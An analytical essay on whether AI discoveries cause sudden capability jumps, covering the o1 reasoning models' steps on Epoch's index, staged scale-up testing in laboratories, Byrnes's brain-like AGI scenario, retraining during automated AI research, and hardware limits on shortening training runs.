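Yudkowsky replied that the research leading to AGI might be just as neglected. He asked whether Christiano's view depended on the decisive research being in the mainstream. Christiano agreed that something like this was essential to his view, and he expected any approach close to transforming the world to have more work behind it than language models had in 2021.

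A commenter made a more direct case for an abrupt switch. While a new method is worse than the standard one, it gets little money, which leaves more room for rapid improvement once everyone changes over. Early cars existed for years without threatening horses, then replaced them. Christiano thought this example supported his own view, because many poor cars came before the good ones. The commenter answered that surprises can be rare and still matter most, because a few inventions have far more impact than the rest.

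Part of this disagreement disappears if we distinguish the size of each step from the speed of the whole change. Suppose a neglected method makes compute 500 times as effective, but its inventors can afford only a thousandth of the frontier's compute. Their model performs like one trained by existing methods with half the frontier's compute, so it looks worse than frontier models. A large company then tests the method at a hundredth and a tenth of full scale before training a full-sized model. These three models perform like ones trained by the old methods with 5, 50 and 500 times the frontier's compute. There are intermediate models, as Christiano would expect, but the company might train the first two within a couple of weeks. Staged testing limits the size of each step much more reliably than it limits the speed of the whole change.

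Another commenter suggested that a new idea usually changes the rate of progress without causing a jump, because its first version is only slightly better than what came before. Someone replied that ideas that seem new often only keep an existing trend going. Computer chips improved steadily for decades even though engineers had to replace one technique with another.

### The steps to o1

OpenAI's first reasoning models, the o1 series, are a useful test of these arguments because they came more than two years after the early published experiments. If a long delay were enough to smooth a discovery, these models should have arrived without a visible jump in capability.

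They didn't. In a 2026 edition of the Epoch Capabilities Index from Epoch AI, the five largest increases in the record after GPT-4 were:

| Model | Release date | Score | Increase in record | Days since previous record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 6.6 | 84 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 6.0 | 96 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | 3.2 | 49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 | 2.8 | 42 |
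| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.5 | 58 |

OpenAI released o1-preview on the same day as o1-mini. o1-preview scored slightly lower, at 135.8, still 5.8 points above the previous record. The table ends before GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166 in another edition. That score would make its step about 3.5 points.

The two steps in 2024 were therefore about twice as large as any other step in the table. Together they make up 35% of the rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, the record holder in June 2026. That share is well above Christiano's guess of 10%, though he was talking about technology in general and might not count a 6-point step as a big jump.

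The size of the jump depends on the trend used for comparison. Epoch AI estimates that models without this kind of reasoning improved by 6 points a year, so each step equaled about a year of progress at that rate. Since September 2024 the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year, and at that rate each step equals about five months of progress.

Some of the difference in step size also comes from timing, because the record had longer to build up before each of the 2024 steps. It rose by 6.0 points in the 96 days before o1 and by 3.2 points in the 49 days before GPT-5.5 Pro, which is almost the same pace.

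From o1 to Claude Fable 5, the record rose by about 13.4 points a year, more than twice the rate for models without reasoning, so the two steps do not fully explain the faster trend. The discovery seems to have brought both a jump and a steeper slope, although other changes in the same period, including growing budgets, could have contributed to the slope.

A large step also gives the company that makes it a longer lead. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*, o1 stayed at the top of the index for just over three months, about twice the median and longer than any model except GPT-4. A jump followed by a pause can look much like steady progress when averaged over a year or more.

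### How certain are these steps?

The errors in these scores are large compared with the steps. The 90% interval for o1-mini runs from 133.0 to 138.0. The previous record, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, has no interval because Epoch AI fixes its score at 130 to set the scale. On these figures, the first step could be anywhere from 3 to 8 points. The second step is a little more certain, because the intervals for o1-mini and o1 don't overlap.

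An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, with data up to December 2025, gives a smaller first step of about 4.1 points. It dates a Gemini 1.5 Pro score of 132.3 to May 2024. The later edition separates two versions of that model and assigns the high score to the one released on 24 September, twelve days after o1-preview. This change of date accounts for most of the difference between the two estimates.

In the earlier analysis, which also covers older models, the record rose by about 8.7 points with GPT-3.5 and 7.2 with GPT-4. The steps in 2024 are therefore unusual only among models since GPT-4. The older scores are very uncertain (GPT-3.5's interval runs from 104 to 122) because few benchmarks cover models from before 2023.

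Another way to measure capability makes the o1 models look ordinary. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Epoch AI includes these figures:

| Model | Release date | Task length (minutes) | Increase over previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18.7 | 2.2× |
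| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22.2 | 1.2× |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new version | October 2024 | 29.6 | 1.3× |
| o1 | December 2024 | 39.2 | 1.3× |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56.1 | 1.4× |
| o3 | April 2025 | 91.3 | 1.6× |

The largest increase in these estimates came from a model released before o1-preview. The estimates are uncertain, and the interval for o1-preview runs from about 12 to 41 minutes. One plausible explanation is that the early reasoning models improved most at subjects such as mathematics, which count for more in some measures than others. Whether a discovery looks like a jump can depend on the measure.

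Epoch AI found an acceleration on its index. It fitted two connected straight lines, and in the best fit the slope rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5 on 8 April 2024. The 90% interval for the ratio of the new slope to the old was 1.3 to 3.1. The interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024, so the estimated change came before any reasoning model was on sale.

This doesn't rule out reasoning models as the cause. Epoch AI's two lines have to meet, so they can't include a jump, and a sudden rise in September may make the bend appear earlier than it was. The early date for Gemini 1.5 Pro's score would have a similar effect. Epoch AI compared the two lines with a single straight line, but not with a line that jumps or with a smooth exponential curve. The analysis is good evidence that progress became faster, but it can't distinguish a jump from a change in slope.

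Even if the o1 jump were measured perfectly, it would be only one episode, and people discuss it because it stands out. Nobody knows how large the jump would have been if OpenAI had used the idea sooner. The o1 models also used more computation to answer each question, which accounts for part of the gain. The episode does show that a discovery can spend years in development and still arrive in noticeable steps.

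### Jumps that only outsiders see

If a company improves its models steadily but releases them rarely, the public sees a series of jumps. OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra had a small effect of this kind, because its staff saw two new models while customers saw only GPT-6.2.

Christiano thought that when new approaches in large fields seem to come from nowhere, it is mostly because big private projects have kept quiet about them. A team might put in 20 person-years of work before announcing anything, so outsiders see a discontinuity even though the team had plenty of data along the way. He thought even these apparent jumps were becoming rarer.

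Secrecy can cause a jump even if progress follows his picture of two crossing curves. In the example above, the new approach gains 16 points a year on the old one. If its developers kept it private until six months after it caught up, the best public result would jump by 8 points on the day of release, and nobody outside would have had any warning.

The same could be true of o1, since OpenAI's earlier experiments remain private. The first 6.6-point step might have been several smaller ones inside the company.

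Releasing an unfinished model can make the public record smoother. If OpenAI had waited for the full o1, models from Google and Anthropic would have raised the record to 135.2 by mid-December, and o1 would then have raised it by 7.5 points at once. OpenAI instead chose to release o1-preview and o1-mini early, which replaced that jump with two smaller ones. This is the clearest case in the index of an intermediate model spreading a discovery's effect over smaller steps.

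## When could a discovery avoid staged scale-up?

A discovery can skip most of staged scale-up if it improves a model that already exists, or if it needs so little compute that even the full-sized run is small. A laboratory can also decide not to wait for its larger tests. Gains that don't show up in small models are a less straightforward case, because laboratories that use a scaling ladder usually discard the methods that would produce them.

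### Improving a finished model

A better prompt needs no training, so anyone who thinks of one can try it on the strongest model they have access to and use it the same day.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews five ways to improve a model after its initial training. Developers can write better prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, or add scaffolding, which is software that organises a task and calls the model as needed. They can also have the model produce several answers and pick the best, or generate data for further training.

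The researchers compared these methods by estimating how much extra training compute would have brought the same improvement. According to Epoch AI's summary of the study, some methods improved performance as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would have, at less than 1% of the cost.

A gain of 20 applies only to particular tasks, though. A web browser helps a model answer questions about recent events but does little to help it solve geometry problems. Developers now also train models to reason step by step and use tools, so the methods from 2023 probably improve current models less.

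Some of these methods also shift computation from training to use. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and a program can recognise a correct answer. Twenty independent attempts raise the chance of at least one correct answer to 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, but require 20 times as much computation as one attempt.

Further post-training can improve the model itself. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* reports that the average evaluation score of OLMoE Instruct, a small open model, rose from 35 to 48 in its second version, with most of the pretraining unchanged. The essay counts some late pretraining on high-quality text as post-training, so some of the gain may not have come from changing a finished model.

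DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a cleaner example, because its large gain in mathematics came from reinforcement learning alone. The run took about 4,200 chip-days, roughly a fortieth of the chip-days that Beam's pretraining took on newer chips. Such methods have also had an effect across the field. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well several trends predicted held-back data, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four capability measures, driven by reasoning models.

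Methods of this kind shorten the delay, and they can also produce jumps in capability. A laboratory can apply a new prompt or training method directly to its best model, so no weaker version has to come first. Most such improvements are small, and a company can release them one at a time, which makes progress smoother. But reasoning models brought the two largest jumps in the Epoch Capabilities Index since GPT-4.

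Quick gains complicate safety testing because a model can become more capable after its developer has evaluated it. METR (2024) ran preliminary experiments on how much modest extra effort could improve agents (systems that use a model to carry out tasks) based on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. METR's example evaluation protocol includes a safety margin for such gains, which could come from the developer before the next evaluation, or from malicious or reckless outsiders, particularly if someone steals the model's parameters.

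Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) considers how much faster progress could be without retraining if AI systems did all AI research and each improvement sped up the next. In one version of its simple model, every new algorithm takes effect immediately, as a better prompt or a more efficient way of running the AI might. In the other, half the compute goes to continually retraining the AI. The table shows how many months each version takes to reach infinite capability, though real systems would reach some other limit first.

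| Doublings in efficiency needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, 100-day initial run | Retraining, 30-day initial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the process two to three and a half times as long. Forethought separately calculated a slowdown of only about 20%, assuming that laboratories gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up.

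Forethought calls this a rough research note, and the version without retraining generously assumes an endless supply of improvements that work on an existing model. Better prompts and tools can probably bring out only so much ability from a finished model, so researchers would eventually need a new one. There is good evidence that gains without retraining can be large, but much weaker evidence that they could continue for long without new base models.

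### A new paradigm that needs little compute

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that a small group could develop artificial superintelligence (ASI) with almost no warning. By ASI he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every field. He doesn't think large language models will ever become ASI, though he doesn't argue for this in the post. He expects ASI to come from a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the human brain's.

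Byrnes's main evidence is the brain. He regards the cortex as a mostly uniform learning algorithm that starts out random, and the design of the whole brain has to fit in a fairly small genome. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and rockets. He concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered yet.

He guesses that training a human-level system of this kind would take about a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the system would need around 2 × 10²² FLOP, less than a tenth of the compute in the largest tests on Beam's ladder. Ten H100 chips at their full advertised speed could train it in about 23 days. Tests at a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of that compute would take less than three days in total, so a scaling ladder would add almost no delay.

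Cheap training wouldn't cause a jump if the research were slow, but Byrnes also expects that getting from the first impressive version to ASI will take only about 0 to 30 person-years of work. He argues that language models become useful quickly by imitating human text, but that relying on imitation makes it hard for them to go far beyond existing human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself from the start. By the time it could do intellectual work that language models can't, its developers would have solved most of the problems that might stop it from becoming superhuman.

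He compares this to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting it to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, he says, but making it far better than any human took very little more. He therefore expects the new approach to go from seemingly irrelevant to ASI in two years at most, and perhaps within a single training run. Its developers might never release an intermediate version, since they wouldn't need revenue to pay for compute, and their engineers could make more progress by improving the system than by turning it into a product.

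A commenter on the post accepts that a new paradigm is possible but argues that it would not arrive this way. The first working version would probably be inefficient. Someone would then run it on a huge cluster, and it would automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU. Developers could also combine an incomplete version with language models, so some of its benefits would arrive early.

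The commenter thinks the main delay would come from improving algorithms from, say, a thousandth of the brain's compute efficiency to the same efficiency. At the threefold annual improvement that Epoch AI estimates for current methods, this would take more than six years. Byrnes doesn't think that rate would apply. He returned to the subject in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), and in a July 2026 addition to the original post he says that language models' continuing efficiency gains come largely from the models' dependence on data and compute. Gundlach and colleagues' measurements give this some support, since the team attributes most past progress to methods that help more as compute grows.

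The commenter also used the history of Go to estimate how much compute it takes to pass through the human range. Tenfold more compute seems to have improved AlphaZero by two to four standard deviations of human players' ability. Going from skilled to strongly superhuman, a gap of about 5.5 standard deviations, would then take roughly 30 to 300 times as much compute. Starting from 2 × 10²² FLOP, that is at most 6 × 10²⁴, only about twice what Beam's pretraining used. But the commenter expects returns of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase when AI systems are matching top humans. At that rate, the same gain would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute, or about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than twice Grok 3's total. Better algorithms could reduce the compute needed, but developing them would take time.

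Another objection is that evolution builds brains through small changes, each of which has to be useful. If the brain's algorithm contains 20 innovations, an AI with only some of them should already be somewhat capable, and finding the rest could take years. Byrnes answers that such a system might do nothing that language models can't, in which case few people would notice it. Someone else pointed out that although the first steam engines developed gradually, engineers who copied a modern one piece by piece might get nothing to work until they added the last part.

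The commenter thinks developers could also train a brain-like system on human text, which would make it useful sooner and its progress smoother. But Byrnes thinks that forcing it to imitate people would hinder its understanding and leave it no better than a language model.

For the sudden version of this scenario, several things would have to be true:

- An undiscovered learning method can match the brain, and language models don't reach superintelligence first.
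- Even its early versions need little compute.
- It is unimpressive until it is nearly complete, both alone and in combination with existing models.
- Very little research separates the first impressive version from a superhuman one.

These four premises support each other, so they are not independent. Still, if early versions needed a thousand times more compute than Byrnes expects, only well-funded laboratories could build them, and staged testing would matter again.

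The brain shows that efficient general learning is possible, but not that engineers would reach it in a single step. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, a June 2026 essay, says it isn't clear that models have become much better at learning from limited data in recent years, as opposed to training on more and better data. That leaves room for a better method, but one that needs less data might need more computation for each example. Byrnes puts the new paradigm perhaps 5 to 25 years away. If he is right, the delay between idea and effect would be very short and the jump enormous, but the case for this is almost entirely theoretical.

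### Gains that small models hide

In the earlier table of invented methods, the growing method made small models worse but would have been worth a factor of 2.7 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The 2022 revision of how to divide compute between model size and data is a similar real example. Forethought reports that the old and new rules work about equally well at 10²⁰ FLOP, but that the new one is worth a factor of 10 or more at frontier scale. Researchers who compared the two only at 10²⁰ FLOP would have had no reason to switch.

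Small experiments also don't explain most of the past progress in training methods. Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold improvement by removing innovations from small models and measuring the effect. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10, and they estimated that the ones they hadn't tested accounted for less than another factor of 10. If the original estimate was right, at least a 220-fold improvement remained unexplained.

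The table shows how much a ladder like Beam's could miss. It gives a method's gain in the final run if the method is exactly as good as the old one on a particular rung and its gain grows by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in compute. The growth rates used are 1.2, from the invented method, and 2.4, measured for the transformer.

| Compute at which the method breaks even | Growth of 1.2 | Growth of 2.4 |
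|---|---|---|
| 1/6,100 of the final run | 2.0 | 27 |
| 1/2,200 of the final run | 1.8 | 19 |
| 1/15 of the final run | 1.2 | 2.8 |

A team that rejected a method for showing no benefit in the smallest test could therefore miss a 27-fold gain. Missing a large gain this way is much less likely at the largest test. For a method that broke even there to give a tenfold gain in the final run, its gain would have to grow about sevenfold with each tenfold increase in compute, far faster than the transformer's did.

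A benefit that appears abruptly would be harder to predict. *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting*, a 2024 proposal, suggests training very large networks at an extremely high learning rate, in the hope that they eventually find a solution that works well on new data while needing less data and compute. It predicts poor performance until near the end of training. The technique is still unproven, but if this prediction is right, researchers who stopped after an early comparison would reject the method however large their model was.

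An ability can also appear suddenly when the improvement behind it is gradual. If a task has 50 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole task about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task about 60% of the time. Researchers who measured only completed tasks in small models could easily miss steady progress on the individual steps.

To find hidden gains, researchers can look at the trend as well as the latest result, and keep a method that is losing by less on each rung. They can also retest some rejected methods with more compute. On Beam's ladder, ten tests that each used ten times the compute of the smallest rung would together use less than 2% of the final run's compute. DeepMind's researchers found the better rule for dividing compute after studying how the best model size changed across compute budgets. A comparison at one small budget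 would have hidden the difference.

Growing budgets also make such methods easier to notice. Forethought thinks that raising training runs from about 10²⁷ FLOP to 10³² might let researchers find many methods that they cannot find today. If so, further increases in compute could keep producing new ideas as well as larger models.

This route usually leads to a longer delay and then a larger jump. In Forethought's example, a method that would give a gain of 3 if found today might give 100 if found later, when researchers had more compute. A laboratory would get the jump without the delay only if it put the method in a large run despite weak results on the ladder, perhaps because the method had theoretical support or also made training more stable.

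There is good evidence that some gains grow with scale, but it is much less clear that any important method has ever shown no benefit at all in small models. The transformer already had a large advantage at around 10¹⁵ FLOP. For methods that nobody retested at larger scale, there is no record of how much they would have helped.

### Skipping the larger tests

A laboratory confident in a method, or afraid of losing to a competitor, could take it straight from a small test to its largest run. Whether this saves compute depends on how likely it is that the skipped intermediate test would reveal a serious problem.

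Let T be the compute used in the test, as a share of the final run. Let p be the chance that the test would reveal a serious problem, and W the share of the final run that the problem would otherwise waste. On average, the test saves compute if:

p × W > T

For the top rung of Beam's ladder, T was about 1/15. If engineers noticed the problem a third of the way through the final run and had to start again, the test would be worthwhile whenever p was above 20%. If they noticed it only at the end, the test would be worthwhile whenever p was above about 7%.

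Shazeer estimated offhand that promising improvements fail to work well together about half the time. Many of those failures would be mild, but a bundle of changes that nobody has tested together could easily pass the 20% threshold. A single change that other companies have already used in several large models might not pass it.

A laboratory in a race may care more about time than compute. A test with a fifteenth of the compute of a 90-day final run takes 6 days on the same chips, or 30 days on a fifth of them. If a failure in the final run would cause a 30-day delay, skipping the 6-day test saves time on average when the chance of failure, p, is below 20%, while skipping the 30-day test saves time unless failure is certain. Competitive pressure should therefore lead laboratories to give their tests more chips, or to run them while other teams prepare the data, before it leads them to abandon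 testing.

Large tests don't prevent every problem. GPT-4.5's final run started badly despite OpenAI's large trial runs. An early estimate put completion two years away, roughly eight times the length of the largest runs in Epoch AI's table. OpenAI still released the model in February 2025, but its difficulties suggest how much a laboratory would risk with even less preparation.

A large run can also waste compute without obviously failing. Developers who followed OpenAI's 2020 scaling law trained oversized models, but these were still better than earlier ones, so the waste was easy to miss. Adding more scale-up stages that followed the same law would have repeated the mistake, so the developers needed different experiments.

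Skipping staged tests mainly shortens the delay before a discovery affects frontier models. It makes the jump in capability larger only if the discovery is so powerful that a test model would have beaten the existing frontier.

There is little public evidence of how often teams take an unproven method straight from a small model to the largest one. Neither Reflection AI's report on Beam nor the accounts from Google and OpenAI describe a team doing this deliberately. Companies have little reason to publicise runs they abandon, so failed attempts could be more common than they appear.

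## How far could the delay be shortened?

Better forecasts from small models could remove much of the testing, but testing is only part of the delay. In a hypothetical schedule, an idea goes through four scale-up experiments lasting one, two, four and eight weeks, then a 13-week final run and nine weeks of post-training and safety evaluation, for a total of 37 weeks. If researchers could reliably predict the final result from the first experiment, they could skip the other three, which would cut the total by 38%, to 23 weeks.

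| Rungs the laboratory still needs | Weeks of testing | Total weeks | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 15 | 37 | none |
| The first three | 7 | 29 | 22% |
| The first two | 3 | 25 | 32% |
| Only the first | 1 | 23 | 38% |

Skipping the eight-week rung alone would achieve more than half of the possible reduction in the delay. This is encouraging because forecasting from the third rung is much easier than from the first.

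The final run stays in the schedule because developers have to train the large model before anyone can use it, even if they have a forecast of its results. They then have to turn it into a product. These two stages account for 22 of the remaining 23 weeks.

Overlapping the tests reduces the time that prediction can save. A team with enough chips could train all four rungs at once, which would cut testing from 15 weeks to eight. The total would then be 30 weeks, and perfect prediction would save only seven more, or 23%. But this wastes a lot of compute, because most ideas fail early, and the largest tests would already be running by then. It also doesn't work when a researcher needs the result of one test to design the next.

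A bolder team could start the final run after the third rung and do the eight-week test alongside it. If the test went well, the idea would reach a frontier model eight weeks sooner. If it went badly, the team would stop the final run and start again, no later than if it had waited for the test result. With a 20% chance of a bad result, the team would waste an average of 12% of a final run's compute.

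An idea that is ready sooner may still have to wait for the next big run. If a laboratory starts one every 39 weeks, finishing the tests 14 weeks earlier gives an idea a 36% chance of getting into an earlier run, which saves 39 weeks. The other 64% of ideas save no time, so the average saving is still 14 weeks.

Laboratories could also run better tests. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* discussed how abundant AI labour might help, for example by removing subtle bugs and stopping experiments early, though some thought the effect would be small. Stopping early can mislead, as in the long Qwen3.5 runs, where the early leaders fell behind in the final phase.

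It may be possible to shorten the last 22 weeks too. In August 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch assumed that nobody could fit frontier pretraining and post-training into a quarter. Its median release date for Reflection AI's first flagship model was 25 January 2027, but the model, Beam, came out on 16 October 2026, at the early edge of the 80% interval. FutureSearch noted that new computing capacity had come online only in June. If pretraining began then, Beam took about 15 to 20 weeks from the start of the run to release. However, Beam is a much smaller project than the largest frontier models.

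### How close to full scale must the last test be?

Skipping the largest test is safe only if a smaller one would give the same result. People who study whether AI could automate its own development disagree about how small that test can be. One participant in an online discussion guessed that developers usually show that a new training method works at a scale within a factor of 100 of the final run's compute. The participant, who didn't work at a frontier company and admitted having no first-hand evidence, argued that many ideas have looked good with small budgets and then failed at larger scales, especially when combined with a company's existing methods.

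Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, described the same problem in an interview with Patel. He said that some changes help small models but hurt large ones, and that researchers have to use trend lines and intuition to guess which. He thought laboratories had to keep training large models partly because nothing else provides the same information.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has argued that history counts against this view. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. If progress depended on tests near the size of those runs, the tests should have become scarcer and progress in methods should have slowed over the past decade.

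The reply is that a company's budget for experiments can grow along with its final run. Suppose a company has enough compute for ten final runs and uses half of it on tests at a hundredth of full scale. It can run 500 tests. If the final run and the total compute both grow a hundredfold, it can still run 500 tests at a hundredth of the new scale. The person who made this reply conceded that the field as a whole might be running fewer such tests, and that companies now share less of what they learn.

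Davidson answered that laboratories seemed to have expanded their final runs faster than their total compute, though he wasn't confident. He guessed that the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run had become "a bit smaller" over the decade. A drop that small would not have caused much of a slowdown, so his historical argument is fairly weak. Recent spending leaves room for many tests. On Epoch AI's figures, a fifth of OpenAI's 2024 spending on R&D compute outside final runs would have paid for nearly 190 tests, each costing 1% as much as all the final runs combined.

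The discovery of new methods may also have slowed. Forethought points out that the growing advantage of a method such as the transformer can look like a steady stream of new discoveries.

Another participant questioned why a larger final run should require larger tests. If the factor-of-100 view were strictly true, much of today's progress would be irrelevant to models trained with a thousand times more compute, yet developers still use transformers and mixture-of-experts layers. The same person suggested that a laboratory could aim for a smaller final model and run many tests near that size. At the threefold annual improvement that Epoch AI estimates, making the final run a tenth as large gives up about two years of progress in methods, but each test at a given fraction of full scale then needs a tenth as much compute.

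Technical reports from 2026 are better evidence than the historical argument because they describe what companies tested. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) warns that the apparent benefit of a new method or dataset often shrinks as compute grows. Yet it compared two ways of arranging experts in a model using only models with 365 million to 2.6 billion active parameters. The final model has about 35 billion and trained on far more tokens per parameter than most of the company's architecture tests use.

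Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how the company tested each change on three models spanning a hundredfold range of compute, and kept the change if a curve fitted to the results suggested it would help at full scale. Magic also trained a model at a tenth of full scale every few weeks and a full-sized one every few months. It found that many changes that improve tiny models don't improve big ones.

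| Company | Largest test | Share of final run's compute |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI | Top rung of Beam's ladder | About 1/15 |
| Magic | Regular scale-up of its recipe | 1/10 |
| Microsoft AI | One comparison of expert layouts | About 1/800 to 1/1,500 |

The first share assumes that the ladder used Beam's ratio of tokens to parameters, and the last assumes 100 to 200 tokens per parameter, Microsoft AI's usual range for architecture tests. Companies may therefore need only a thousandth of the final compute to judge some individual changes, but they still want to test the whole recipe at around a tenth. If this pattern is typical, better prediction will do more to reduce the number of large tests than to eliminate the last one.

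Testing a full-sized model doesn't require a full-length training run. Microsoft AI's ladder goes up to 35.6 billion active parameters, slightly more than the final model. At 100 tokens per parameter, training a model of that size would take about an eighth of the final run's compute. Such a test could reveal problems caused by the model's size, but not problems that appear only late in a long run.

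### Using better methods to shorten the run

A laboratory can use a more efficient method to train a better model in the same time, or an equally good one in less time. In a March 2025 note for Forethought, Davidson used this choice to estimate how much retraining would slow progress once AI systems did all AI research.

He first left out retraining and roughly estimated that the efficiency of AI software would have to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubled, though the true number could be as low as two or higher than ten. Progress would accelerate because better software makes the AI researchers more productive, so they improve the software faster.

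He then divided each generation of AI into two steps, improving the software and retraining the model. To double the overall pace, both steps have to take half as long. Five doublings of efficiency, a factor of 32, make the AI researchers good enough to finish the first step in half the time. The laboratory uses a sixth doubling to halve the training time, by training an equally good model with half the compute rather than a still better model.

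The pace therefore doubles after six software doublings instead of five, and the acceleration takes about 20% longer. Retraining matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If one software doubling would double the pace without retraining, two would be needed with it.

Davidson's note also contains the numerical model from the last section, which gave a much larger slowdown. It starts with an AI that can do all AI research, trained for 100 days with 10²⁹ FLOP. Early on, continual retraining adds little to the 100 days already completed. As algorithms improve, each operation counts for more:

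| Days after the initial run | Total effective training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁹ |
| 60 | 1.6 × 10²⁹ |
| 100 | 2.5 × 10²⁹ |
| 200 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra operations, and the AI's productivity as a researcher rises in proportion to it. By day 200, effective compute is 13 times its starting value in this table, although the note's text gives the increase as 100-fold.

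Retraining makes the explosive acceleration take about three times as long if the initial training run lasts 100 days, but only about twice as long if it lasts 30.

The two calculations differ because they assume different things about what happens before AI takes over the research. The 20% estimate assumes that laboratories gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up, so that a 100-day run would have shrunk to about ten days by the time software was improving ten times as fast as today. The numerical model starts at roughly that tenfold pace, but with a run that still takes 100 days. It fits a scenario in which automation arrives suddenly, before laboratories have prepared by shortening their runs.

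Some of the slowdown in the numerical model comes from devoting less compute to research, not from waiting. The version without retraining devotes all its compute to research, while the version with retraining devotes only half. By Davidson's figures, this change alone doubles the time needed to double the total amount of research, so it could explain nearly all of the twofold slowdown with 30-day runs. The extra delay with 100-day runs is a better measure of how much long training slows progress.

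The 20% estimate may also be too high, since it assumes that research stops while the new model trains. Researchers could keep working, as they do now. But the estimate could be far too low if laboratories can't shorten their training runs as easily as it assumes. Davidson says that retraining would then slow progress much more.

### Can more chips make a run shorter?

How a method saves compute affects whether it saves time. A model learns through a series of updates, and each one has to finish before the next can start. If a method halves the number of updates, the run takes half as long on the same chips. If it instead halves the arithmetic in each update, the run gets shorter only to the extent that the chips can finish each update sooner.

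Each update in Beam's pretraining was already short, which left little time to save. According to Reflection AI, the warm-up took 3,547 updates and 178.5 billion tokens, or about 50 million tokens per update. At that batch size, the whole run needed about 473,000 updates. The run took less than four weeks, so each update lasted no more than about 5.1 seconds. In that time, every token had to go through 52 layers and the corrections had to come back through them. To finish in one week, each update would have had to take less than 1.3 seconds.

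Adding chips reduces the arithmetic each one does, but they still have to communicate. In the most common arrangement, several copies of the model process different parts of a batch and then combine their results. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate that each copy has to receive almost two numbers per parameter at every update, however many copies there are.

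Suppose an update takes 5 seconds, of which 4 are arithmetic that more chips can share and 1 is communication that they can't shorten. A 13-week run would then change as follows:

| Number of chips | Seconds per update | Length of run (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| Original number | 5.00 | 13.0 |
| 2 times as many | 3.00 | 7.8 |
| 4 times as many | 2.00 | 5.2 |
| 16 times as many | 1.25 | 3.3 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 2.6 |

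The first extra chips help a lot, but going from 4 times as many chips to 16 times as many saves less than two weeks. Engineers can make some of the communication happen while the chips do arithmetic, so a real system could do better than this.

Current training runs are still some way below these limits. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that, for a three-month run, moving data between and within chips would start to significantly reduce efficiency above about 10²⁸ FLOP, and that runs above about 10³¹ FLOP would be infeasible. Mohri and colleagues used a figure of around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest current run. The estimated limits are theoretical and assume 2024 chips and networks. Much larger batches, or wider models with fewer layers, would raise them.

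The limits would be lower for shorter runs. If data grows in proportion to model size, the number of tokens D grows with the square root of training compute C. With a fixed batch size b and a minimum time τ for each update, the shortest possible run is:

T = (D/b) × τ, which is proportional to √C

The largest feasible run therefore shrinks with the square of the time available. The amount of work per chip in each update leads to the same rule for the point where efficiency starts to fall. Applied to the three-month estimates, it gives:

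| Length of run | Efficiency starts to fall (FLOP) | Upper limit (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks | 10²⁸ | 10³¹ |
| 4 weeks | 9 × 10²⁶ | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| 1 week | 6 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁸ |

A rough extension of these results suggests that a laboratory with enough chips could do one of today's largest runs in a month without much waste. A one-week run of that size looks possible but inefficient. This estimate ignores the extra layers in larger models, which make updates slower, and the larger batches that big runs can often use, which reduce the number of updates.

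The other way to use more chips is to train with larger batches, since a model that processes twice as much text per update needs half as many updates for the same amount of text. *Seesaw* (2025) explains that above a critical batch size, the model learns less from each example, which limits the gain in speed. The efficient batch size usually grows during training, so developers often begin with small batches and increase them.

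Using very large batches too early can waste a lot of time. *COPUS* (2026) compares a fixed large batch with a system that adjusts both the batch size and the way chips share the work. On a 3-billion-parameter model, the fixed batch took 47 minutes to reach a loss of 6.2, while the adaptive system took less than two minutes. A loss of 6.2 is very high, so the comparison covers only the start of training. Adding thousands of chips to a run may therefore help little in its first phase.

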